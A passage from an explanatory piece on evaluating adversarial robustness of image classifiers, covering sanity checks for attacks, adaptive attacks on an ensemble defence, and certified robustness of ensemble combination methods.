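| Loss-surface plots | The loss rises sharply, then drops or jumps about | A plot shows one or two of a CIFAR image's 3,072 dimensions |
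| Test problem built to contain an adversarial example | The attack often fails to find it | Natural adversarial examples may be harder to find |

The checks are more informative together if the attacks fail for different reasons. Just running more attacks may add little. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) reports that, for the top-ranked CIFAR-10 defences, using 17 attacks instead of one changed the measured robustness by less than one percentage point. That is encouraging for those defences, but general-purpose attacks can all miss the same weakness. The multi-resolution ensemble's measured robustness fell by 51 points under an attack designed for its structure.

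Certification avoids the problem of weak attacks by proving that no change up to a given size alters the prediction. It therefore gives a lower limit on robustness, whereas an attack gives an upper one. *CEAR* (2026) compares the certified robustness of different ways of combining ensemble members. On handwritten digits, a geometric median, which limits the influence of outlying predictions much as CrossMax tries to, worked best for small changes. On TinyImageNet, where the members were less confident, giving more weight to reliable members worked better at almost every size of change. Certification can underestimate robustness, because failing to prove that an image is safe does not mean that an adversarial example exists.
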